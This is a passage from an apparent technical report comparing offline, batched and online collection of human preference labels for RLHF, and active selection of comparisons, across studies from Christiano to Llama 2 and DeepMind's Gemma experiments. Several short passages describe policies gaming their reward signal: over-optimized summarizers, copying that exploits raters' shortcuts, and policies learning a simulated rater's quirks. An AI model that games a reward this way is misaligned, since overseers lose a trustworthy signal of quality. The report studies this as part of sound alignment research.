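In the example of length and politeness, d is 2 and the long polite answer's squared coefficient is 4, so offline and online collection need similar numbers of comparisons. If only 1% of comparisons had tested politeness, the squared coefficient would be 101, and by this formula online collection would need about one-fiftieth as many comparisons as offline collection.

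In theory, therefore, online collection has no general advantage. A fixed dataset is better when its source already gives excellent answers often, and about as good when it covers the plausible answers evenly. Online collection needs fewer labels when the best answers are rare in the data. But the coefficient depends on which answer is best, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need more comparisons. Online guarantees don't require knowing the best answer.

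### Where the guarantees stop

Developers can't run the algorithms as the theorems describe them because, as Xiong and colleagues note, uncertainty has no exact formula for neural networks. Developers use heuristics instead. One is to train five reward models and measure their disagreement. Another is to use a variant of the current policy as the enhancer, such as a snapshot from a different point in training, as Bai and colleagues did, or the best of n samples under a reward model. Best-of-n sampling keeps the enhancer close to the original policy, with a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for eight samples. But it favors high-scoring answers, which are not always the most uncertain ones.

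XPO avoids explicit uncertainty estimates, but its training objective becomes harder to optimize as β shrinks, which is when exploration is most needed. The theorem's setting for α also depends on coverability and the reward range, both unknown in practice. The DEPO experiments used features from a frozen language model, a bonus scaled by trial and error, and three rounds of updates, far fewer than the 4,300 batches that the linear theory gives for 512 features.

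Theoretical and experimental results also differ on which answers to compare. Xie and colleagues show that drawing both answers from the current policy can prevent exploration when β is small, which is why XPO takes one from the starting model. In the DEPO experiments, drawing both from the current policy gave a final win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% for drawing one from the previous policy and one from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comparing closely matched answers is more informative. An old model's answer may lose too often to be informative, although using it preserves the guarantee.

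The guarantees also assume that all raters judge by the same hidden scores and that those scores do not change. The uncertainty formula never discounts old comparisons, so if a developer revises the rating guidelines, the bonus stays small on questions where raters would now answer differently.

The basic protocol assumes that each judgment arrives before the next question. Delays have a limited effect on the choice of questions, because u doesn't depend on the raters' choices and a method can count pairs still waiting for a judgment when it computes u. But the policy can't improve until the judgments arrive, and a method that drops bad answers as it learns will keep asking about them in the meantime.

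## What did experiments with human raters find when they compared the two?

In theory, new judgments help most when the old ones cover the best answers poorly, but nobody can measure that coverage directly. Researchers can instead test whether new judgments help by training one policy on comparisons gathered in advance and another on a similar number gathered during training, then checking which policy does better. This is expensive with human raters, because each policy needs its own labels and the final comparison needs more. The tests below date from 2017 to 2022, when developers were moving from continuous collection to batches.

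### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one variant, the reward model received all its comparisons at the beginning of training, when the agent still moved almost at random. In the full method, comparisons continued throughout training, at a rate that fell by about half each time the number of steps doubled. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the untrained agent and the rest showed it as it learned.

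A program, rather than a person, judged the clips in this test. It always chose the clip with the higher true score, which the team also used to measure the agent's performance. On the robot tasks, each variant had 700 labels, and the results are averages over five runs. On the Atari games, the full method had 5,500 labels and the offline variant apparently had 5,000, and most results are averages over three runs.

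The offline variant did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same long volley indefinitely. This probably happened because a beginner's clips show many lost points and very few won ones, so the reward model could learn that missing the ball is bad but had little evidence about winning. Christiano and colleagues concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning".

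The result probably overstates what a language model would gain. An agent that starts with random moves has no data from most of the game, whereas a language model trained on a large amount of text already gives a good answer some of the time. Its starting answers therefore cover more of what a good policy would do.

In separate runs with real raters, 5,500 human comparisons worked as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse on most Atari games, and often only as well as 3,300 from the program. Christiano and colleagues list human error and disagreement between contractors as possible causes. Another is that contractors, unlike the program, worked at uneven rates, so their labels could bunch up on a narrow part of the game. On one robot task, progress was irregular because a single contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule, whereas a rater who falls behind on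 a fixed dataset only delays its delivery.

### Style and summarization

Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online collection with human raters, using the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. In the offline arm, raters judged only the starting model's answers. In the online arm, the researchers collected labels on the front-loaded schedule described earlier and retrained the reward model 19 times.

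In two of the tasks, which tested style, the policy continued a book excerpt either in a positive, happy tone or with vivid physical description. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies tied 50–50 on positive tone, and the online policy won 52–48 on description. Each comparison used 1,024 excerpts, judged by the majority vote of three raters. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so neither result shows a difference.

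Online collection had little left to improve, since an offline policy trained on 20,000 labels beat the one trained on 5,000 by only 52–48 and 53–47. The team also adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold the divergence at 10 for positive tone and 6 for description. This kept the policies close to the starting model, so the original comparisons remained relevant.

The other two tasks were summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles. With 60,000 labels in each arm, raters preferred the online policy on both. The same table of results also compares online policies trained on different numbers of labels:

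| Matchup | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Online with 60,000 labels vs. offline with 60,000 | 64–36 | 65–35 |
| Online with 60,000 labels vs. online with 30,000 | 40–60 | 62–38 |
| Online with 60,000 labels vs. online with 15,000 | 79–21 | 47–53 |

In their introduction, Ziegler and colleagues give the online win rate on Reddit posts as 71% instead of 64%, without explaining the difference. The 71% may be a slip, since it is also how often the online policy copied whole sentences from the posts.

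The lower rows show how much chance can affect the results. More labels should not make a policy worse, yet the policy trained on 60,000 labels lost 40–60 to one trained on half as many on Reddit posts, and 47–53 to one trained on a quarter as many on news. Each policy came from a single training run. The team considered randomness between runs the largest source of error but lacked the resources to estimate it. If that randomness can move a result 10 points in the wrong direction, margins of 14 and 15 points are suggestive but not conclusive, though they are somewhat more convincing because both point the same way.

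Results were similarly uncertain on ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The online policy scored 28.7 on news articles and the offline policy 25.6, but on Reddit posts they scored 11.2 and 11.1. Ziegler and colleagues warn in a footnote that the gap on news could be "largely noise". An online policy trained on only 15,000 labels scored 29.6 on news, higher than either.

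It is also unclear what the raters were rewarding. The online policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by people in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that raters looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The final judges came from the same labeling company as the training raters, so a policy that learned these raters' shortcuts better would win the comparison even if its summaries were no more useful. However, when the researchers read the offline policy's summaries themselves, they often found them inaccurate, which suggests a real difference in quality.

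The design also removed one advantage of offline collection, which is that a developer can take weeks to check the raters' work. The team had expected online collection to be crucial, so it asked the labeling company for fast turnaround on every label, including those for the offline arm. The experiment therefore does not show how an offline policy would do with labels checked that carefully.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online collection was necessary for their best summarization results, but it was so hard to run and check that they planned to collect data in batches in future. To support this plan, they cited a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues, in which online and batched training performed about equally well in simulation.

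### The first large batches

OpenAI followed this plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models on a growing pool of comparisons. Adding up the sources that they list gives the following totals:

| Generation | Comparisons so far | Summaries added since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | Summaries by people and by a first model trained to imitate them |
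| 2 | 41,914 | Newer imitation models, and the best of 8 summaries according to the first reward model |
| 3 | 47,145 | A policy trained against the first reward model, and the best of 8 or 63 summaries according to the second |
| 4 | 64,709 | Three policies trained against the third reward model, and the best of up to 512 summaries according to it |

About 69% of the comparisons in the last batch included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but only 23% did in the final pool as a whole. Nearly two thirds of the comparisons in that pool involved only summaries by people and imitation models. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample, and they expected a simpler scheme to work as well.

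In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times larger. Besides collecting data in batches, the team had switched to larger models, trained its raters more closely and changed the learning algorithm. It did not run an online or a single-batch arm, so the policy's success can't be credited to batching.

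One of their experiments used human raters to measure the harm from keeping old labels. The team trained a series of policies against the third reward model, with optimization ranging from light to very heavy, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked the summaries less even as the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. The team published samples from an over-trained policy with a KL divergence of 250, while its final policies, trained against the fourth reward model, had KL divergences of 14 and 18.

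### An equal-budget test at Anthropic

The clearest test of new judgments against old ones came from the 2022 Anthropic project with the weekly updates. In the first test, raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on the weekly data to one trained only on earlier data. That test was unfair because the newer assistant was also trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings.

The team therefore ran a controlled version with two datasets of equal size. One contained the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the project's first stage, and the other contained about 15,000 comparisons each from the first stage, the stage with answers picked by an early reward model, and the weekly rounds. The team trained a separate reward model on each dataset and a policy with 52 billion parameters against each reward model, using the same settings. Raters then compared snapshots from both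 runs and clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

The number of labels was equal, so the gain came from which answers people had judged. Raters had to return after the first reward model existed to label two thirds of the mixture, which makes this a direct comparison of batched and offline collection. The team did not test a mixture without the weekly rounds, so the experiment does not show which later stage of collection mattered. The benefit may have come mostly from showing raters answers that an early reward model scored highly, which a developer can do once, without a weekly cycle.

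Other differences may also have helped the mixture. The prompts for reinforcement learning came partly from the comparisons, so the two arms trained on different prompts. The group of raters changed during the project, and the team expected its quality to improve, so the later labels may have been more careful. Each arm was also a single run, which in Ziegler's experiment was enough to reverse the expected order of two policies.

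### Weekly batches for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the same procedure on a much larger scale. Raters wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose the better one and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of its chat model. The team considered it important to collect new comparisons on its latest models before training each version.

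For the first four versions, the latest model wrote many answers to each prompt and was trained to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. The fifth version added PPO after this step. From the third version on, the chat model scored higher than ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, according to Meta's own reward models. Because those reward models might favor answers like the ones they were trained on, the team also used GPT-4 as a judge, and the latest version won more than 60% of those comparisons.

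Human raters saw a smaller lead than automatic judges did. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts with three raters each, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the rest, a 53% win rate excluding ties. Developers who use automatic judges to track progress between rounds can therefore overestimate it.

The Llama 2 team did not train a version without the new batches, and the number of comparisons, the set of prompts and the algorithm all changed along the way. The results therefore show that a model can improve steadily with batched collection, but not how much of the improvement batched collection caused. To check for overoptimization, the team scored the policies with a second reward model trained on varied public data. They found no sign that the two reward models' scores were diverging, and they suggest that the frequent updates may have prevented this.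 But two reward models can share the same mistakes, as in the similar test at Anthropic.

### How a batched round works

These projects differ in details but follow roughly the same steps in each round:

1. The developer chooses several models for raters to compare, including the latest policy and usually some older ones.
2. Raters compare their answers, and the developer sets some comparisons aside for testing.
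3. The developer adds the new comparisons to the old ones and trains a new reward model on the whole pool.
4. The developer trains a new policy against that reward model, usually from the original starting model.
5. The new policy joins the previous one in the next round, so the raters' choices also show which is better.

The second step also lets developers check the raters. Raters may gradually change their standards over a project that lasts months, and the resulting change in the labels would look like a change in the model. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the same imitation model and the human-written summaries. Neither source changed, so a shift in the raters' preference between them would have meant that the raters had changed. The preference stayed roughly constant. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test the accuracy of its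 reward models.

In all three batched projects, the developers kept their old comparisons. The online system of Christiano and colleagues instead trained its reward model for Atari games on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that recent ones had enough influence. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it had dropped almost half of them. The projects offer little evidence on whether it is better to keep or discard old comparisons. The Anthropic test compared two mixtures of equal size, so it shows that replacing old comparisons with new ones helps when the budget is fixed, but not that discarding old ones helps. Meta's team found no harm in keeping its public comparisons of other models' answers.

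Training on older answers can also preserve a model's abilities. The third version of Llama 2's chat model was trained only on answers sampled from the second version. It improved overall but became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then included the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, though it published no figures.

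Each time Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model from scratch, they made a single pass over the labels to avoid overfitting a small dataset. If they had instead continued training the same model, with a full pass over the pool at each update, it would have trained on the first labels 20 times by the end and on the last labels only once. Meta's team, like Anthropic's, trained a new policy for each version, always from the same base model. Starting afresh takes more computation, but a new policy doesn't inherit tendencies that an earlier reward model wrongly encouraged.

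RLHF makes a policy's answers more alike, so other teams besides Anthropic's also drew comparisons from several models at once. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies with KL penalties of different strengths, which reached divergences of about 4, 9 and 19. Meta drew the two answers in each comparison from two versions of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The best temperature changed during the project, so Meta's team had to readjust it as the model changed. When the reward model chose among 10 to 100 answers from a policy that had been through RLHF, the highest-scoring answers came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3.

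Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models. Anthropic collected an average of roughly 4,400 helpfulness comparisons in each weekly round. Meta collected 14 batches averaging about 100,000 comparisons each, with nearly three batches for each new version of the chat model.

No project reports how much an extra round adds when everything else stays the same. The gains probably shrink over successive rounds, because raters more often found the two answers hard to tell apart in the later Llama 2 batches. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 81% of pairs where they had marked one answer "significantly better", but on only 55% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure", close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

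Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of comparisons needed rises quickly as the score gap shrinks. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, 19 comparisons are enough to distinguish a 1-point gap from an even split, but a half-point gap requires about 67 and a quarter-point gap about 260. Likewise, when a round improves the policy half as much, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons to tell that it helped.

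Meta's reward models were nevertheless still becoming more accurate with each batch when the project ended. Stiennon and colleagues found that a reward model for summaries gained about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy each time the number of comparisons doubled, from 8,000 up to 64,000.

### Later work

Few groups outside large companies can afford to ask raters back every week. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe for training in rounds without that expense. They trained preference models on a varied set of public comparisons, then used these models instead of raters to judge the policy's new answers. They report that a model fine-tuned on example answers and then trained this way reached state-of-the-art performance using only public data.

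Dong and colleagues' recipe repeats the cycle of sampling and retraining but collects no new human judgments. All the human comparisons are older than the policy, so a mistake in the preference model can persist through every round. They write that training in rounds is widely reported to beat offline training by a large margin. Their recipe can support that claim for training on new answers, but not for training on new human labels.

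Commercial developers are in a better position to test new labels, but they publish little about them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their alignment methods, describes how Meta turned Llama 2's comparisons into reward models and reports finding no related information in follow-up work. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Many new projects use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data. An outside researcher who wanted to repeat the Anthropic test on a current model would probably have to pay for both sets of comparisons.

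## How many labels can be saved by choosing which answers to compare?

In the equal-budget test at Anthropic, two datasets of the same size produced assistants of different quality, mainly because raters had judged different answers. A developer can go further and choose each comparison by how informative it is likely to be, which is called active query selection. Researchers usually report the benefit as a multiple. If one method needs 10,000 labels to reach a given quality and another needs 50,000, the first is five times as label-efficient. Reported multiples for active selection range from one, meaning no saving, to more than ten, and one projection reaches a thousand.

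### Asking where reward models disagree

Suppose a developer trains three reward models on slightly different samples of the same comparisons, then asks each one how likely a rater is to prefer the first answer in two new pairs:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Pair B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.107 |

The three models' predictions average 50% for both pairs. For pair A, every model predicts that raters would split evenly, so one rater's choice can't show which model is right. For pair B, the models disagree. If the rater prefers the first answer and the developer initially trusted all three models equally, the probabilities that the models are right become 60%, 7% and 33%.

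Statisticians call the uncertainty in pair A *aleatoric* because it comes from chance in the raters' choices, which no amount of data removes. The uncertainty in pair B is *epistemic* because it comes from missing knowledge, which a label can supply. Most active selection methods look for epistemic uncertainty by training several models, called an *ensemble*, and measuring how much their predictions differ.

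Christiano and colleagues (2017) drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they showed to raters, and chose the pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. They trained each model on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so the models tended to disagree where there was little evidence. They also ran the method with randomly chosen pairs. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) count that active selection saved labels on about three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks, and did worse than random choice on some of the others.

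High variance among reward models' predictions doesn't guarantee that a question is useful. Three models may give very different predictions about which of two falls is worse, but the answer won't help a robot learn to run. Christiano and colleagues wrote that a system should ideally choose the question with the highest expected value of information, and left that to future work.

### Do ensembles know where a language model is wrong?

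Gleave and Irving tested the same idea on text and found no saving. They fine-tuned several copies of a 417-million-parameter language model into reward models, giving each copy a new random final layer and its own random half of the training data. The data were human comparisons of summaries, collected by Stiennon's team at OpenAI, with the labels hidden at first. At each step the algorithm drew 16 pairs at random, picked one and received its label, until it had 4,096 labels.

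Over five runs, none of three rules for selecting pairs produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. The first rule took the pair on which the ensemble disagreed most, the second took the pair whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%, and the third took the pair scored highest by a randomly chosen member of the ensemble. The second rule probably failed because it can't distinguish pairs the ensemble hasn't learned to predict from pairs on which raters are split. Raters' choices between summaries are often close to chance, so the rule uses labels on pairs with no clear winner.

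To see why the ensemble's disagreement didn't help either, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a reward model trained on the full dataset. Because they then knew the exact probability behind every label, they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. They suspect that the ensemble's models were too alike because all started from the same pretrained model. Larger ensembles and larger models did slightly better. They also note that the algorithm could choose only among existing pairs, and that newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

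More recent methods put many small networks, called *heads*, on top of one large model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) freezes a language model and trains several independent heads to turn its internal representation of an answer into a score. The average of the scores is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. This takes little compute because only the heads train. But if the frozen model doesn't represent some feature of an answer, none of the heads can use it, so they may agree and all be wrong. The feature-based bonus in DEPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs no ensemble.

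### Gains of two to five times

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported that good query selection reached high performance with far fewer labels. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws a plausible reward model at random and finds the answer it scores highest. It repeats this with a second random draw, then asks raters to compare the two answers. Bad answers are rarely chosen, because an answer is chosen only if a sampled model scores it highest, but an answer that might be excellent is chosen often until there is enough evidence to judge it. Both the quality of the uncertainty estimate and the selection rule strongly affected the result.

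Others applied active selection to DPO-style training, or added an uncertainty bonus to the training objective, as XPO does. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) put the gains in this earlier literature at two to five times, and note that it used a much narrower range of prompts than they did. They also point out that Dwaracherla's team, which included Asghari, updated only the reward model and not the language model.

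These multiples depend heavily on the method they are measured against. For example, offline training might win 60% of comparisons with a fixed opponent after 20,000 labels and 65% after 200,000. A new method that reaches 65% after 20,000 labels would be ten times as label-efficient, but its win rate at 20,000 labels would be only five points higher. The more slowly the old method improves with extra labels, the larger the multiple for the same gain in win rate. That improvement may well be slow, since Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues in which large increases in preference data improved RLHF only slightly.

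### The Google DeepMind experiment

Asghari's team at Google DeepMind compared four ways of collecting labels. All four started from the same model, a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma that had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. The prompts came from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. The team used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Each training prompt produced one comparison, and the prompts came in batches of 64, so a full run had 3,125 batches.

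During the experiment, a reward model chose between the answers in place of human raters. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into a probability that one would be preferred, and drew a random choice from that probability.

| Algorithm | Pairs that the simulated rater compares | When the models learn |
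|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two answers from the starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two answers from the policy trained in the previous round | Every 400 batches, from scratch, on all labels so far |
| Online | Two answers picked at random from 16 by the current policy | After every batch of 64 |
| Information-directed | The two of those 16 answers whose comparison is most uncertain | After every batch of 64 |

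The periodic algorithm is a form of batched collection. Asghari and colleagues say that it improves as the rounds get shorter, but that each extra round requires retraining both models. Their online algorithm avoids this by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

In each update, the policy writes answers and the reward model estimates the probability p that answer y would beat answer y′. The policy's parameters θ then move by

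$$\Delta\theta = \left(p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

The first term makes y more likely if it would probably win and less likely if it would probably lose. With p at 0.8 and ε at zero, the likely winner gets a push of +0.3 and the likely loser, with the pair in reverse order, gets −0.3. The second term keeps the policy near π̄, a moving average of its own recent versions. Most of the methods described so far penalize distance from the fixed starting model. Because π̄ follows the policy, the policy can move far from the starting model in small steps.

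The small positive number ε is called an *affirmative nudge*. Without it, the win rate of online training rises for a while and then collapses. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse final policies than the nudge, which prevented the collapse at the original learning rate. A plausible reason for the collapse is that the pushes cancel out without the nudge, so probability taken from losing answers can drift to text that nobody has judged. If ε were 0.02, the pushes in the example would be +0.32 and −0.28, so on balance training would favor answers that the policy already writes.

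### How the algorithm chooses a pair

The information-directed algorithm adds heads to the reward model to measure its uncertainty. One head gives the ordinary score that trains the policy. Another 200 small networks form an ensemble of 100 pairs. In each pair, one network keeps its random initial weights and the other is trained on the raters' choices. Each pair scores an answer by adding the outputs of its two networks to the ordinary score.

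The untrained networks keep the members from becoming too similar. Suppose one of these networks adds 2 points to a certain kind of answer. If raters have judged many such answers, its trained partner learns to subtract about 2, and the member's score ends up close to the others'. If raters have judged none, the 2 points remain, and each of the other 99 members has its own random error on those answers. Disagreement therefore shrinks only for the kinds of answers that raters have judged. The team estimates that all these heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

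For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm computes every member's predicted probability for each pair and sends the rater the pair on which those probabilities vary most.

One prompt in the paper asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a rater's choice would show only which wording they preferred. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning. Random selection can easily pick pairs that differ only in wording, especially on prompts with short answers.

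### What online updating added, and what query selection added

The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's, averaged over the 1,000 evaluation prompts.

Asghari and colleagues report a label-saving factor only for this complete system. They say that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each brought "enormous gains", and that all three alternatives did much better than offline training. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, in the research newsletter The Weekly Salt, the periodic and plain online algorithms helped but did not close the gap to the full system. If query selection reduced the labels needed by a factor of two to five here, as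 in earlier work, the other changes would account for roughly another factor of two to five.

The comparison between the plain online and information-directed algorithms isolates the effect of query selection well. Both draw 16 answers from the current policy, use the nudge and update after every batch. They differ in how they choose which pair to compare and in the extra heads, but the team found that the larger type of head did not improve the other algorithms.

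The comparison between offline and online training is harder to interpret, because the algorithms differ in more than the timing of the labels. Besides the labeled pair, the online algorithm trains on the answers among the 16 that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and it repeats this on a second batch of prompts that the rater never sees. The simulated rater judged only a quarter of the pairs in each online policy update. The offline policy trains on one random pair per prompt, without the nudge. A frozen reward model could score 16 answers just as easily, so a developer could probably use some of these techniques without collecting any labels during training. Each algorithm, including the offline one, was tuned by trial and error.

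Developers also can't use the 20,000-label figure to compare online collection with collection in batches. The periodic algorithm collects its first 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, on the starting model's answers, exactly as offline training does. At 20,000 labels it could not yet have benefited from a new policy, as it could have with shorter rounds.

Online training without a separate reward model, in the style of online DPO, improved somewhat on the offline algorithm but stayed well behind the online algorithm with one. A reward model can apply what it learned from one label to many answers that no rater saw. The online algorithm relies on this heavily, generating 32 answers for every label, compared with four for the offline algorithm. At the point where the two match, however, they have generated similar totals, about 640,000 answers for the information-directed policy and 800,000 for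 the offline one.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that their algorithm would need one million labels to match offline training on one billion. To get there, they fitted a curve of the same form to each algorithm's win rates:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. When the two curves reach the same win rate, the ratio of offline to information-directed labels is

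$$\text{gain}(n) \propto n^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}$$

where b₁ belongs to the information-directed algorithm and b₀ to the offline one. The gain therefore grows without limit whenever b₁ is larger than b₀. A gain of ten at 20,000 labels and a thousand at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2 between them. If the ratio were 1.9, the gain at a million labels would be about 340, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500. Even a modest error in the fit changes the projection several times over.

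The projection also goes far beyond the data. Its one million labels for the information-directed algorithm are five times that algorithm's longest run, but its one billion offline labels are 5,000 times the longest offline run. One billion is also about 700 times the number of comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2, so nobody is likely to check the offline part.

The curve may have the wrong shape. It approaches a win rate of 100%, which the policy can't reach if the starting model already answers some prompts as well as possible. On the sentiment question, for example, no answer can do much better than a correct "Positive." If a tenth of the prompts were like that and the rater split evenly on them, the maximum win rate would be 95%. The two curves may also level off at different heights. If answers from the starting model don't cover what a much better policy would write, offline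 training may never match the information-directed algorithm, and no finite multiple would describe the gain. If the information-directed curve flattens first, the true multiple would be smaller than the projection.

The measured tenfold gain does not depend on any of these assumptions. The Weekly Salt's reviewer similarly calls the improvement within the simulator the most solid result and advises more care with the scaling claim.

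### A reward model as rater and judge

As in the experiment of Tang and colleagues, the simulated rater also judges the final policies, so a policy that exploits its quirks wins more comparisons. Every algorithm can benefit from this, so the bias doesn't automatically favor one of them. But an algorithm that explores efficiently should learn the simulator's quirks sooner, along with its sensible preferences, and learning either raises the win rate.

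The simulated rater is also easier to learn from than a group of people. It uses one fixed set of scores and draws its choices from the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model uses to interpret them. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policies so that its choices would be too complex for them to imitate easily, and they hope the results will therefore carry over to people. But a larger simulator still doesn't reproduce the disagreements among raters or the shortcuts that Ziegler's raters seem to have taken. Active selection could make these problems worse, because the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most may also be the hardest for people to judge, and the simulator doesn't model fatigue or confusion.

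Its judgments also arrive instantly. With real raters, a full run would pause 3,125 times to wait for 64 new choices each time, unless the system kept training on older labels in the meantime.

Other groups can't easily check the result, because the prompts are internal and Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend "to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results".

The nearest independent evidence comes from *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), which cites the DeepMind work but does not rerun its algorithm. The paper compares its own method, also called AERO, with three online methods, including online DPO, which samples passively, and SEA, a 2024 method that combines an ensemble with Thompson sampling. All the methods trained on the same number of labels, up to 30,000, using public prompts and small open models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. SEA did better than online DPO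 on both models, and AERO did slightly but consistently better than SEA. Since all of these methods learn from the current policy's answers, the result supports the claim that query selection improves on online training alone. One reward model again supplied both the labels and the main win rate. A further test used an outside judge, and the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model was run only once.

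### Choosing which prompts deserve a label

Asghari's algorithm collects one label on every prompt, even when all the reward models already agree, and the team lists prompt selection as future work. Singhal and colleagues designed AERO to select prompts. The current policy generates 20 answers to each prompt, and every member of an ensemble votes for the answer it rates highest. AERO then computes the entropy of the votes, which is 0 if all members pick the same answer. With ten members, it is 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers and 2.30 if each picks a different one. In each batch, AERO looks for the cutoff that best separates high entropies from low ones, and the rater judges only the prompts above it.

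For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair about which it is most confident. These synthetic labels train only the policy, because training the ensemble on them could reinforce its mistakes. The algorithm also discards pairs on which the individual members expect a nearly even split. It would therefore drop pair A in the earlier example and keep pair B, whereas the simpler rule in Gleave and Irving's test could not distinguish the two.

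Labeled and synthetic pairs save different resources, and the multiples that researchers report also refer to different resources. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also select prompts. Their method groups similar prompts, tries a few from each group and returns to the groups whose answers the policy ranks least accurately. They report a threefold saving in computation with a reward model as the annotator, which doesn't mean that a developer could hire a third as many raters.

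### Choosing questions about recorded behavior

Active selection can choose its comparisons from existing data. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed set of unscored recordings of simulated robots' movements. Its algorithm can ask for at most ten comparisons per task, all between recordings in the set. It then uses the resulting reward model to score the whole set and trains a policy on it without any further movement by the robot. In this report's terms, this is offline collection with active query selection, although the algorithm waits for each answer before choosing its next question.

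The algorithm trains several reward models and, for each, a value function V, which estimates the total reward that follows from a situation. It picks the two recordings, τ₁ and τ₂, that maximize

$$\left| \big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big) \right|$$

Suppose one value function gives τ₁ a score of 8 and τ₂ a score of 3, while another gives them 5 and 6. The first rates τ₁ higher by 5 points and the second rates τ₂ higher by 1, so the expression equals 6. If both functions had rated τ₁ higher by the same amount, the expression would be zero and the algorithm would choose a different pair. The aim is to learn which behavior is best, so the reward model need not be accurate everywhere. Yang and colleagues argue that choosing questions by ordinary disagreement can waste them on situations that a good policy would never reach, like the two ways of falling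 over.

They tested this on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Three of their variants used the same training method and differed only in how they chose the ten questions. The averages over the seven tasks are:

| How the algorithm chose its questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 58.1 |
| Greatest disagreement between reward models | 56.8 |
| Greatest disagreement about value, as in OPRIDE | 83.5 |

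Ordinary disagreement did worse than random choice on four of the seven tasks, which resembles the mixed results of 2017. Most of OPRIDE's advantage came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where OPRIDE scored about 79 and the other rules scored below 30. On a different set of ten tasks, Yang and colleagues report an average of 65.3 for OPRIDE (its ten listed scores average 67.3), 57.0 for the best earlier method and 30.4 for one that relied on ordinary disagreement.

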